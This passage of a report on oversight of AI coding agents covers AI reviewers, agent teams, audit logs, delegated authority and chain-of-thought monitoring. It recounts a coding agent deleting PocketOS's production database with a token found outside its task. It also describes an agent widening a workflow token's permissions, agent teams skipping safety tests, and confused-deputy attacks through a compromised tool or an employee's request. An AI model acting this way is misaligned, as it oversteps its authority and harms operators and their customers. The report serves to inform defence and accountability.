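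AI systems that check one another are likely to share blind spots. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the result more when they agree. That trust may be misplaced, because models from competing companies sometimes invent the same package name. An engineer who checks an AI reviewer's findings may also miss whatever the reviewer missed, as Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?*, a case study of the author's own financial software start-up.

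### Smaller changes, fewer prompts and better displays

Dividing work into small pieces is the remedy developers already use most readily. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that small tasks limited changes to a few files and made those changes easier to test. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, people who divided their tasks were also less likely to accept code just because it looked right. These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the experiment on complexity.

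However, dividing work into small changes increases the number of approvals. At Manji's company, agents divided a user interface redesign into eight pull requests, which together changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The engineer reported using AI agents to draft such reviews and checking the findings personally, but the record can't show how closely the engineer checked these eight. Dividing a change can also separate parts that are dangerous only in combination, such as the billing service's new package and its new permission.

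Another approach is to ask for approval only when an action could do serious harm. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People may think harder about a rare, meaningful decision than about a routine one. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the gap does not measure how many dangerous actions they catch.

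It is hard to tell which actions are consequential. Publishing a package clearly is, but changing one word in a workflow file may look routine. An automated classifier can sort some of them, though the one in Anthropic's test let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating supervisors. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer has approved a long series of changes. These proposals are reasonable, but neither group tested them on people who review agents' code.

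A dependency display could show reviewers what the diff leaves out. It might list every package that a change adds, mark those that run scripts during installation, and show any new permissions beside them. One developer in the interviews asks the agent for something similar, a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request. Such a diagram may repeat the agent's own mistakes, whereas an ordinary program can read the lock file and workflow files directly. Dhanorkar and colleagues propose that diff tools also show a change's purpose and likely effects. Rahman and colleagues want tools to separate what an agent claims from what a person has checked. Neither study tested whether such displays help reviewers catch more, and reviewers might only skim a long list of packages.

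### AI reviewers

Many companies now have a second model review an agent's work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. They could read the project's code and run tests but had no internet access.

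Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. More effort reduced the share accepted, from 67% at low effort to 45% at high effort for the largest model, Opus 5.5, and from 78% to 51% for the smallest, Haiku 5.5. False alarms were much rarer, with the models rejecting about 9% of the correct changes across all the reviews.

These cases were hard by design, since every wrong change had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose harness uses this kind of review. The prompt told the models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect, and to treat security remarks as feedback. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well an AI reviewer would catch a risky permission if instructed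 to look for one.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents can lead to less checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the job among eight coders. The comparison covered five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 a patient or less, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender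 that had to avoid misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing a single agent that uses the same model, or by testing the team on only one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Using another model to read the transcripts, they found that agents in teams tested the finished program less often, discovered fewer of its harmful results, and were less likely to try to fix those they did discover. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but a much smaller share of the gap in the recommender task.

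Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable arrangement was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding only the safety coder raised it by 26 points, and adding only the specification raised it by 15.

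The researchers chose the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their standard, but that balance may not be the right one. They also did not test dependencies or workflow permissions. Still, software teams often divide work by file or component, so an agent can do its own part correctly without checking how the parts combine. The experiment suggests giving one reviewer explicit responsibility for the whole change and the power to fix it.

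### When human review works

Some evidence suggests that people have become more careful with agents' code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, because more changes can get a review while each reviewer approves more readily. However, for 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's work if researchers count that developer as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

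Developers also say they apply stricter standards to agents. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. In practice, He and colleagues observed a little of this caution. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

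Reviews helped most clearly when the reviewer did more than read the diff. Manji asked the company's two engineers when their reviews had made a difference, and both described testing a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One ran a new test five times on their own machine and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the pipeline, and the change's author fixed it before the merge. Both engineers said review added little when they only reread the diff or confirmed what the automated checks had already shown.

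Changes are sometimes merged even after a reviewer finds a problem. The same engineer approved two other agent-built pull requests on condition that someone first correct a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged into the main code without the correction.

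## What can audit logs show about an agent's run?

After an incident, an investigator usually has to combine several logs, because each holds only part of what happened.

### The fields of a complete record

The examples in the right-hand column below come from the invented billing service, whose agent fixed a failed build by updating an invoice library and giving the workflow's token write access.

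| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the billing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What did someone ask the agent to do? | Repair last night's failed build |
| Context supplied | What else did the agent receive? | The build log and the project's instruction file |
| Model requested and model used | Which model did the harness ask for, and which one replied? | A general model name, then a dated version |
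| Harness version | Which software supplied the tools and applied the permissions? | The product's name and version number |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent try, and did it work? | An install command and its output |
| File changes | What did the run leave behind? | Two edited lines and a new lock file |
| Policy decisions | Which actions did a rule allow or block? | A rule allowed the edit to the workflow file |
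| Approvals | Who accepted which action or change? | The developer approved the pull request |
| Times | In what order did things happen? | The permission error came before the edit |
| Parent session | Did another agent start this run? | No, the developer did |

The log needs to record both the model's general name and its dated version, because one name can cover several versions. If it records only the general name, someone who repeats the run later may test a different version without realising it.

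In Kainan and Hershman's proposed session log format, each tool call produces one event before the tool runs and another afterwards, with a shared identifier. A call with no matching result shows only that the agent attempted the call. The tool may have crashed, the harness may have blocked it, or the log may have stopped early. The format requires a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one timestamped event. The model and the parent session are optional, so a valid log may not identify the model that made the change.

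An agent may not use everything the harness makes available, so the audit command described in GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* separates the skills an agent invoked from those that were only installed. GitHub's *Artifacts* explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows also keeps firewall files, which list the web domains a run tried to reach, the firewall's decision on each, and the rules it applied. The files include a copy of the rules from the time of the run, in case someone has changed them since.

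### The billing repair, record by record

Suppose that four weeks after the merge, a security company reports that one of the 14 new packages steals credentials during installation. If the billing service uses GitHub, the main records would show the following.

| Record | The 14 packages | The widened token | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | The library's new version range, and 14 lock-file entries with names, versions and checksums | The edit from `contents: read` to `contents: write`, with author and date | The code inside the packages |
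| Build log | The install command, and the packages' names or just their number, depending on what the package manager prints | The token's permissions in that job | Anything the installation script did without printing |
| Platform audit log | Nothing, because it has no field for installed packages | The runs that followed the edit, and the secrets each job received | The content of the edit |
| Session log | The agent's own install command and its output | The permission error the agent read, followed by its edit | Later runs of the pipeline |

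The investigator can start with the lock file, which leads to the commit that added the malicious package. The build logs then show which jobs ran the install command. GitHub prints the token's permissions in the setup section of each job's log, so the investigator can confirm that the script ran in a job with write access. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, the audit log event for the start of a job lists the secrets that the job received. The session log shows that, before the commit, the agent read two error messages and responded to each with an edit.

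The investigator has to work out that the danger came from the script and the token together. Version history shows the two edits together but not the script. The build log lists the token's permissions and the install command but doesn't indicate that they are connected.

The agent installed the packages in its own workspace while testing the repair, and the pipeline installed them again when it tested the pull request. If the pipeline's test used the edited workflow file, the script had write access before anyone approved the change. An investigator can confirm this order of events only by comparing the times in the build log with the time of the approval.

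### Records without a shared identifier

Investigators can reliably combine logs only if the logs share an identifier for the run or the change. In the billing example, the commit identifier connects version history to the audit log, and the run identifier connects the audit log to the build log. The session log may contain neither, because the agent did most of its work before the commit existed.

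Suppose the developer had three agents working on the billing service that morning, all under one account. The commit appeared at 9:40, and all three session logs contain edits between 9:00 and 10:00, so the investigator can't identify the session from the account and time. With full logs, the investigator could search for the session that changed the invoice library, but two sessions would match if one agent began the update and another finished it. If the logs kept only tool names, the investigator couldn't tell the three sessions apart.

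GitHub's Copilot cloud agent adds a link to the session log in every commit message, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commit names Copilot as its author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

Large customers can stream the prompts and replies from all Copilot products to their own systems. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* shows that audit events from an agent session include a session identifier, while the streamed records include a user, a time, a request identifier and several other fields, but no session identifier. Unless the text of a prompt or reply identifies the session, an investigator has to match the two kinds of record by user and time.

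A run identifier can be ambiguous too. When somebody reruns a pipeline, GitHub keeps the identifier and adds an attempt number. Khelifi and colleagues needed both to tell logs apart, and 18,337 of the logs they collected came from second or later attempts.

### Effects outside every log

GitHub's build logs contain only what a job's steps print. GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents* warns that network calls, file changes and background processes don't appear unless a program prints them. GitHub also destroys its hosted build machines after each job and keeps only their logs. If the malicious script copied a secret to an outside server without printing anything, none of the four records in the billing example would show it. A company that runs its own build machines may have separate network records.

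Misuse of the token is easier to find than misuse of other stolen credentials. The token expires when the job ends, so the script would have to use it quickly, and a push to the repository creates an event in the audit log. Other credentials can stay valid until someone revokes them, and if an attacker uses one on another company's service, the evidence is in that company's logs.

Customers who downloaded the billing software during those four weeks may also have installed the malicious package. The pipeline's logs can show which releases were affected, but not what happened on customers' machines.

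GitHub's dependency graph, which lists a project's packages, is only a partial substitute for a record of what was installed. GitHub builds the graph mainly from manifests and lock files, so the graph can differ from the software that a job built and released.

### How long the records last

| GitHub record | Period available by default |
|---|---|
| List of agent sessions in a company's account | 24 hours |
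| Copilot prompts and replies, on request | 48 hours, once the company has switched this on |
| Git events, such as pushes and copies of a repository | 7 days |
| Build logs | 90 days |
| Audit events for agents | 180 days |

The first and last periods come from GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*, and the second from its *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). After four weeks, the billing service's investigator would still have the build logs but would have lost the record of pushes, which is the best evidence that someone misused the token. After 100 days the build logs would be gone too, leaving version history, the record of the agent's actions on the platform, and whatever the company had saved itself.

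Companies can keep most of these records longer. Some projects can keep build logs for up to 400 days, and large customers can stream audit events, prompts and replies to their own storage. An administrator has to turn streaming on, and GitHub's *Prepare for a security incident* recommends doing so before an incident occurs. Customers on GitHub's free and team plans can't view Git events.

### What half a million agent logs contain

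The *GH-AWTrace* dataset, which Khelifi and colleagues released in November 2026, covers real runs of GitHub Agentic Workflows and gives an idea of what outsiders can recover from an agent's run.

The researchers first searched GitHub for a comment that the compiler writes at the top of every workflow file it generates. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split the search by file size. They confirmed 25,014 workflow files in 5,051 repositories. They then downloaded 4,112,526 run records, dated from August 2025 to September 2026, which give each run's trigger, time and outcome but not the agent's actions. Finally, they tried to download the execution logs for the 2,453,263 runs from the most recent 90 days, since GitHub would already have deleted older logs.

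| Result of the last stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs from the last 90 days | 2,453,263 |
| Runs with no log archive to download | 821,672 |
| Archives downloaded | 1,633,215 |
| Archives with no files in them | 1,070,338 |
| Archives containing logs | 562,877 |

Only about 23% of the runs produced a usable log, but some of the others probably had nothing to log. The researchers checked 2,900 of the empty archives and found that 2,699 came from runs in which GitHub had skipped every visible job. They couldn't say why many other runs had no archive, but possible reasons include deletion, restricted access and unfinished runs.

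The logs can contain the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and the responses. In the examples that Khelifi and colleagues examined, the log included the location and size of the prompt file, but not its full text. GitHub stores the prompt in a separate file attached to the run, and the firewall's decisions in another. Anyone who saves only the execution log may therefore lose the full task, the context and many of the policy decisions.

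The logs show events that a run's outcome does not. In a run for Microsoft's PowerToys project, the harness blocked a command because of a rule against it. The agent said it would try a different approach, then reported that it had published its summary. The log identifies the rule, but it can't show whether the project wanted to prevent the publication or only that particular command. In a .NET run, the model's provider rejected the agent's credentials partway through the work, and the harness retried once before stopping. Nearly a third of the logs (31.7%) come from runs that GitHub marked as failed. Khelifi and colleagues caution that the agent didn't necessarily cause these failures, and it didn't cause the one in the .NET run.

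### What public documentation describes

Public descriptions of agent systems usually explain what an agent can do and what record it leaves, but they are much less clear about who can stop or correct an action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public sources on agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

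| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 |
| Traces of the agent's actions | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independent validators | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Many descriptions were rated partial because the criteria were strict. A promise of human oversight got full credit only if the source specified when the review took place and for which actions. Asking a model to check its own work didn't automatically count as independent validation, and repeating a failed task didn't count as recovery.

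These figures measure public documentation, not the controls companies have. Shi and DiFranzo also favoured sources with enough technical detail to analyse, and one person did the main coding of those sources. Researchers writing a paper on a new coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, which probably explains some of the low numbers. But the other 17 sources followed the same pattern. Eleven clearly described tool use and nine described traces, while at most one clearly described each of the other four functions.

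Shi and DiFranzo apply the same reasoning to changes in a code repository, which usually has an excellent record of edits. The agent's credentials show which files it could change, but not which ones the task allowed it to change.

### The logs that agents write for other software

Most programs keep their own logs while they run. Developers decide what goes into these logs by adding logging statements to the code, and when an agent writes the code, the agent decides. If the repaired billing service later sends a customer the wrong invoice, the operators will look first at its log, and the agent may have left out the entry they need.

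In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from the same 81 popular projects. They used search patterns to find logging statements that a pull request added, changed or removed. In 58.4% of the 77 projects with any such changes, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. The difference in a typical project was about 16%.

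In projects where both groups changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines of changed code. Much of that difference arises because agents submit more small pull requests, which tend to have denser logging. In large pull requests, the two groups' rates were almost identical. Agents followed each project's habits fairly well when logging errors, but were less consistent when logging routine information, such as a note that an operation had finished. Investigators often need those routine entries to establish what a program did before it failed.

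Developers seldom asked agents for better logging, and asking had little effect. Of the 1,308 agent pull requests whose instructions the researchers could read, 61 (4.7%) included an instruction about logging. The paper reports that agents failed to comply with 67% of logging requests, which matches failure on ten of the 15 requests in task descriptions. Agents followed only three of the 36 requests to add logging in projects' instruction files, but some agents may never have received those files. These numbers are small, and the agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date.

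People made 72.5% of the later changes to agents' logging statements, which Ouatiti and colleagues call a hidden maintenance burden. But developers revised the logging slightly more often in human pull requests (81.6%) than in agent ones (77.2%), so agents may not have added to the work. The researchers recommend automated checks that block code without the required logging. These checks can confirm that a logging statement exists, but it is much harder to test whether its message will help anyone.

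### Too much to read

Recording everything would fill some of these gaps, but it can also make the decisive event harder to find. The logs in *GH-AWTrace* average about 100 kilobytes each even after compression, and more than half a million accumulated in 90 days. The session log of the billing repair might contain several hundred events, most of them file reads, searches and test results. In one event, the agent changes one word from "read" to "write", and the harness reports success, as it does for nearly all the others. An investigator who already suspects the token can search for that edit, but one who knows only that a secret has leaked may have to read the whole log.

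Full logs also create risks, because they can contain passwords, customers' data and a detailed account of what employees did all day. Shi and DiFranzo argue that keeping everything can increase surveillance without helping the people an agent has harmed, who often can't see the log.

One way to reduce both problems is to keep only metadata. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, does this in its audit record. According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the record stores who ran an agent or tool, when, and how the action ended, but never the prompts, the tools' arguments or their results. GitHub Agentic Workflows produces a similar summary, with the name, size, duration and outcome of certain tool calls. For the billing repair, a record of this kind might show two successful file edits and one successful command. It would help the investigator establish when the agent worked, but it wouldn't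 show that one of the edits had widened a permission.

Another option is to keep the full content of actions that change something and discard the rest. This would preserve both edits in the billing repair, but it would lose the error message that the agent read beforehand, and with it the evidence that the agent was responding to a real fault and not to an attacker's instructions. A size limit loses information less predictably. GitHub cuts the text of each streamed Copilot record to fit within one megabyte. This affects the longest prompts and replies, and long prompts often contain a lot of outside text. GitHub marks the shortened records, so an investigator knows that something is missing.

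Comparing runs can narrow the search without deleting anything. GitHub's audit command can compare two runs and list new web domains, changed firewall decisions and differences in tool use. This suits an agent that does the same job every night, because a connection to an unfamiliar server stands out. It is less useful for a one-off repair, which has no normal run for comparison.

Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record, linked by a common identifier. An auditor could begin with a short list of consequential actions and open the full entry for any that looked wrong. The company would still have to store the full record long enough to be useful, and protect any passwords the agent had read.

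## Whose authority was the agent acting on?

A log entry usually names an account, which can mislead. If the agent that repaired the billing service used the developer's login, the log would show the developer giving the token write access, though they had asked only for a working build. To establish who allowed the edit, an investigator has to distinguish four roles.

| Role | A developer requests the repair | A nightly workflow starts the repair |
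|---|---|---|
| Account that performed the action | The developer's account | The pipeline's bot account |
| Agent that chose the action | One session of the coding agent | One session of the coding agent |
| Person who set the task | The developer | Whoever wrote the workflow file |
| Person answerable for the result | The head of the billing team | The head of the billing team, if anyone has decided |

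### How a login or token hides the roles

A coding agent on a developer's computer often uses the credentials already saved there, so other systems can't distinguish its actions from the developer's. And if three agents and a release script all use the token of one "build" account, the log shows only that account's name, whichever program acted and whoever gave it the work.

According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, with a user's delegated permissions, or with a mix of both. After an incident, the log may record the tool but not who authorised the action or in what role. GitHub's audit events for agents mark the actor as an agent and separately record the person who initiated the event, though that person may not be the one answerable for the result.

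Until June 2026, GitHub's agentic workflows needed a personal access token, a credential that belongs to one person's account. A nightly run could therefore depend on the token of a developer who knew nothing about it. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) explains that companies can now pay for these runs centrally, without attributing the cost to a user. This avoids linking a run to an uninvolved developer, but it doesn't identify the person on whose authority the agent acted. According to GitHub, some actions, such as writing to another repository or starting the pipeline on a pull request, still need a personal token or a separately registered app.

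### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. An agent that reads public issues becomes one if text posted by a stranger leads it to change code the stranger isn't allowed to change.

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in procurement. A company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents start relying on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

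In such a case, the payment system would record that the procurement agent approved a payment, and the contract system would record that it edited a contract. Both entries would be accurate. An auditor who checked them against the agent's permissions would find nothing wrong, because the attacker acted before the agent used its own account. The guidance warns that such logs look legitimate and delay detection.

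In a simpler example from the guidance, an agent installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't permitted to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them.

One defence is to check the permissions of the person asking as well as those of the agent. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent-based products. Nine described controls on what their agents could access, and some limited an agent to the data its current user was allowed to see. This kind of check would stop the employee who wanted the firewall logs deleted. It might not stop the procurement attack, because the attacker's instructions could reach the agent while it was working for someone authorised to approve payments.

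### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

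The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before release, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one request, called `volumeDelete`, and the deletion took nine seconds.

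The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway kept separate copies for disaster recovery. It restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Railway's account is *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Abdelwahab. Railway's system verified the token and carried out the request, as it would have for a pipeline job. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Each side had a reason to blame the other, but they agree on what the agent sent and that the token allowed far more than the job required.

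The published deletion request contains a token, a command and the volume's identifier. A record of it could show that someone or something with a valid PocketOS credential asked for the deletion, but not that the sender was an agent, what task the agent had, or whether anyone had approved the deletion.

An investigator would need the session log and the agent's instructions to establish whose authority the agent was acting on. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that nobody told the agent to delete the database, but Crane's post doesn't include the session log. The post does include a rule that the agent quoted afterwards, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so it's debatable whether the rule covered the deletion.

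Railway's system checked only that the token gave the agent the technical ability to delete the volume. Authorisation would have required someone with the right to delete the data to request the deletion or agree to it.

The difference is harder to judge when the task is vague. The developer in the billing example might reasonably say that the request covered whatever the repair needed, including write access. A security manager might answer that only the security team can widen a token's permissions. People rely on implied authority too, but a colleague who was unsure would probably ask, and the question would leave a record in an email or chat.

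### Following authority down the chain

The Five Eyes guidance warns that operators don't always see an agent's sub-agents or the long chains of delegation those sub-agents can create. Suppose the agent repairing the billing service delegates the library update to a sub-agent, which runs an install command. A complete record would describe every step in that chain.

| Who or what acts | Identity | Scope | Expiry | Parent |
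|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employee account | Change the billing service's code and workflows | On leaving the team | Head of the billing team |
| Agent | Session 41 | Edit code and dependencies, but not workflow permissions | After two hours | The developer's request |
| Sub-agent | Session 41-B | Edit the manifest and lock file | After 30 minutes | Session 41 |
| Install command | Tool call 7 | Download packages, without access to secrets | When the command ends | Session 41-B |

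The scope should never grow from one row to the next, because nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. With this record, an investigator who found that session 41 had edited the token's permissions would know that the agent had exceeded its authority, even if its credentials allowed the edit. If the agent had respected its scope, it would have fixed the library and asked the developer about the permission. The developer's answer would then be in the record as a new grant.

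The identity column lets an investigator separate the sub-agent's actions from the main agent's. The scope column shows what the delegator allowed, which may differ from what the software permitted. Without the parent column, the chain stops at a sub-agent that no person appears to have started.

The expiry time matters because a permission can remain in force after the reason for granting it has gone. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component, which gives the attacker access to customers' accounts. The guidance recommends checking permission again at every request. It also advises companies to let agents delegate work without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and a recorded chain behind it.

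### Separate identities, short-lived credentials and signed delegation

Giving every agent its own identity stops its actions from appearing under a person's name. This can take only a short script, like the one emlautarom1 shares in *Agent identity*, which makes a coding agent act on GitHub as a named bot instead of as the developer.

Large companies need to manage many such identities, and Microsoft's login service, Entra, now has a system for this. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that each agent belongs to a parent object called a blueprint, and only the blueprint holds a lasting credential, such as a certificate. The blueprint uses this credential to obtain a temporary token for a particular agent, which the agent exchanges for access to the system it needs. The log can then record which agent acted. But anyone who steals the blueprint's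 credential may be able to obtain tokens for all the agents under that blueprint.

A separate identity also doesn't limit what the agent can do. Datadog Security Labs found that companies could still give an Entra agent permission to change the login credentials of any user in the organisation. An attacker who controlled that agent could log in as one of those users, and the log would again record the attacker's actions under a person's name. A separate identity doesn't show who was behind a request either. The procurement agent had its own identity, which helped make the attacker's payments look normal.

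Short-lived credentials leave less time for misuse. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived, and if it had expired after Crane's work on the domains, it would have been useless to the agent. Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, limited to projects the user chooses, but using it doesn't remove an old token from the disk. Even a one-hour credential lasts long enough to cause damage, since the deletion took nine seconds. The billing service's token also expires too late, because the malicious script runs during the job.

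In signed delegation, the person who delegates a task writes down who may do what and until when, then signs this statement with a private cryptographic key. The statement accompanies the agent's request, and the receiving system checks the signature and whether the statement permits the request. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by South and colleagues (2025) that treats delegated authority as limited, auditable and revocable, so that a user's general wish doesn't count as permission for every later action. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends signing authorised commands and checking that nobody has altered the definition of a task.

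If PocketOS had signed a statement that the token was only for managing domains, and Railway had checked it, Railway would have refused the deletion. But a signature can't correct a statement that allows too much. If Crane had signed one that let the agent "manage storage", the deletion would have passed the check. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer understood the statement, or that the agent was following the signer's wishes rather than an instruction hidden in a web page. Signed delegation would do the most to document authority, but it works only if every system in the chain checks the statements, including those run by other companies.

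### Naming someone to answer for the result

Developers disagree about who should answer when an agent makes a mistake. In the IBM interviews, Lee and colleagues report that 8 of the 35 developers raised unclear accountability for agents' actions as a risk, and 16 raised actions that were hard to explain or trace. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One developer's system combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed. Another regarded the agent as "just a tool for the office worker" and would blame the worker if it didn't work well, but a third thought a company shouldn't dismiss an employee over an agent's mistake.

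These numbers don't show how common the problem is. All the developers worked for one company, on user-facing products and not specifically software pipelines. Before the interview, each chose three principles to discuss from a list that included accountability, so a developer who didn't mention it may have been more worried about something else.

A company can decide in advance who is accountable for each agent by naming an owner, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends assigning responsibility for errors clearly. But the owner's name in a record shows only who is accountable. In Kainan and Hershman's invented example, the entry naming Ada as owner and reviewer would be the same whether she had studied all three agent sessions or none of them.

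Shi and DiFranzo argue that human oversight isn't a real control if the person is given the wrong evidence or is brought in after the action has taken effect. They treat a log as evidence for a process in which someone can question those responsible and require a correction, not as a substitute for that process. Crane was responsible for the PocketOS token but didn't know what it could do, and had no chance to intervene before the deletion finished.

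A record would have to include what an owner knew before the action, how long they had to respond and whether they could have stopped it to show that they had real control. By that standard, the developer in the billing example is more answerable for the token's new permission than for the installation script. The permission was in the diff, and the developer had as long as they needed to read it and could have refused the change. The script was inside a package and had already run during the tests.

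A company can sometimes give the owner more control by delaying an action. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, as it already did for those requested through its website. The owner can now cancel a deletion if somebody notices it within that time.

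## Can a log show why an agent made a decision?

In the invented order limiter example, an agent chose a library with a security hole. Suppose the session log shows the agent reading a guide in the project's documentation and then installing the library it recommends. In its reply, the agent wrote that it had picked the library because it was small and well maintained. The log contains two possible explanations, the guide and the library's qualities, and the real one may be something else.

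| | Meaning | In the order limiter's log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | What the agent read, wrote and ran, in order | It read the guide two minutes before installing the library | Whether the guide made any difference |
| Stated reason | The agent's own explanation | The library was small and well maintained | Whether those qualities influenced the choice |
| Cause | Something without which this choice would not have happened, or would have been less likely | No entry | What the agent would have done without it |

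### Events that look like causes

Agents receive a lot of text that has no effect on them, so what an agent read just before a decision may not have caused it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that helped to test TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. The agents sometimes neglected rules stated plainly in the project's instruction file, which the researchers attribute to the length of the sessions. A log of such a session would list the file as part of the context, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed it.

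Agents' decisions can also depend on influences that look too trivial to notice. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which agents chose a tool more often after researchers made its description longer or more positive. It also cites evidence that models writing code prefer services from certain companies, such as Google and Amazon, and sometimes add them without being asked. Such a preference comes from training, so no event in the session log corresponds to it.

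Omissions are even harder to explain. One of the TMAP8 agents had to turn a published model into code and left out a term in an equation, which made the program overestimate the amount of trapped tritium. Bhave and colleagues found the mistake through human review and testing, and traced it to a likely source, an ambiguity in the published paper on the same point. The agent's log would show that the agent read the paper, but would have no entry for the omission.

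The value of an agent's stated reasons also depends on when it gave them. Reasoning that it wrote before an action may have affected the action. The agent writes a pull request description later, and has to persuade a reviewer with it. If someone questions the agent after an incident, the model reads the transcript and writes an explanation that fits it, without access to the calculations behind the original choice. The "confession" that PocketOS's founder published after the database deletion is an explanation of this last kind.

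### What written reasoning can reveal

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. When a model works through a hard problem in writing, its later steps build on the earlier ones, so the written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is part of the process that leads to the answer. For example, writing "the guide recommends this library, so I'll use it" makes an agent more likely to install the library.

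Reading a model's written reasoning helps to detect misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that could see this reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The study described the leading models of the time, now about a year old, as "generally—but not perfectly" monitorable. OpenAI's post about the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reported a worry across the industry that changes in training or further scaling could weaken this kind of monitoring.

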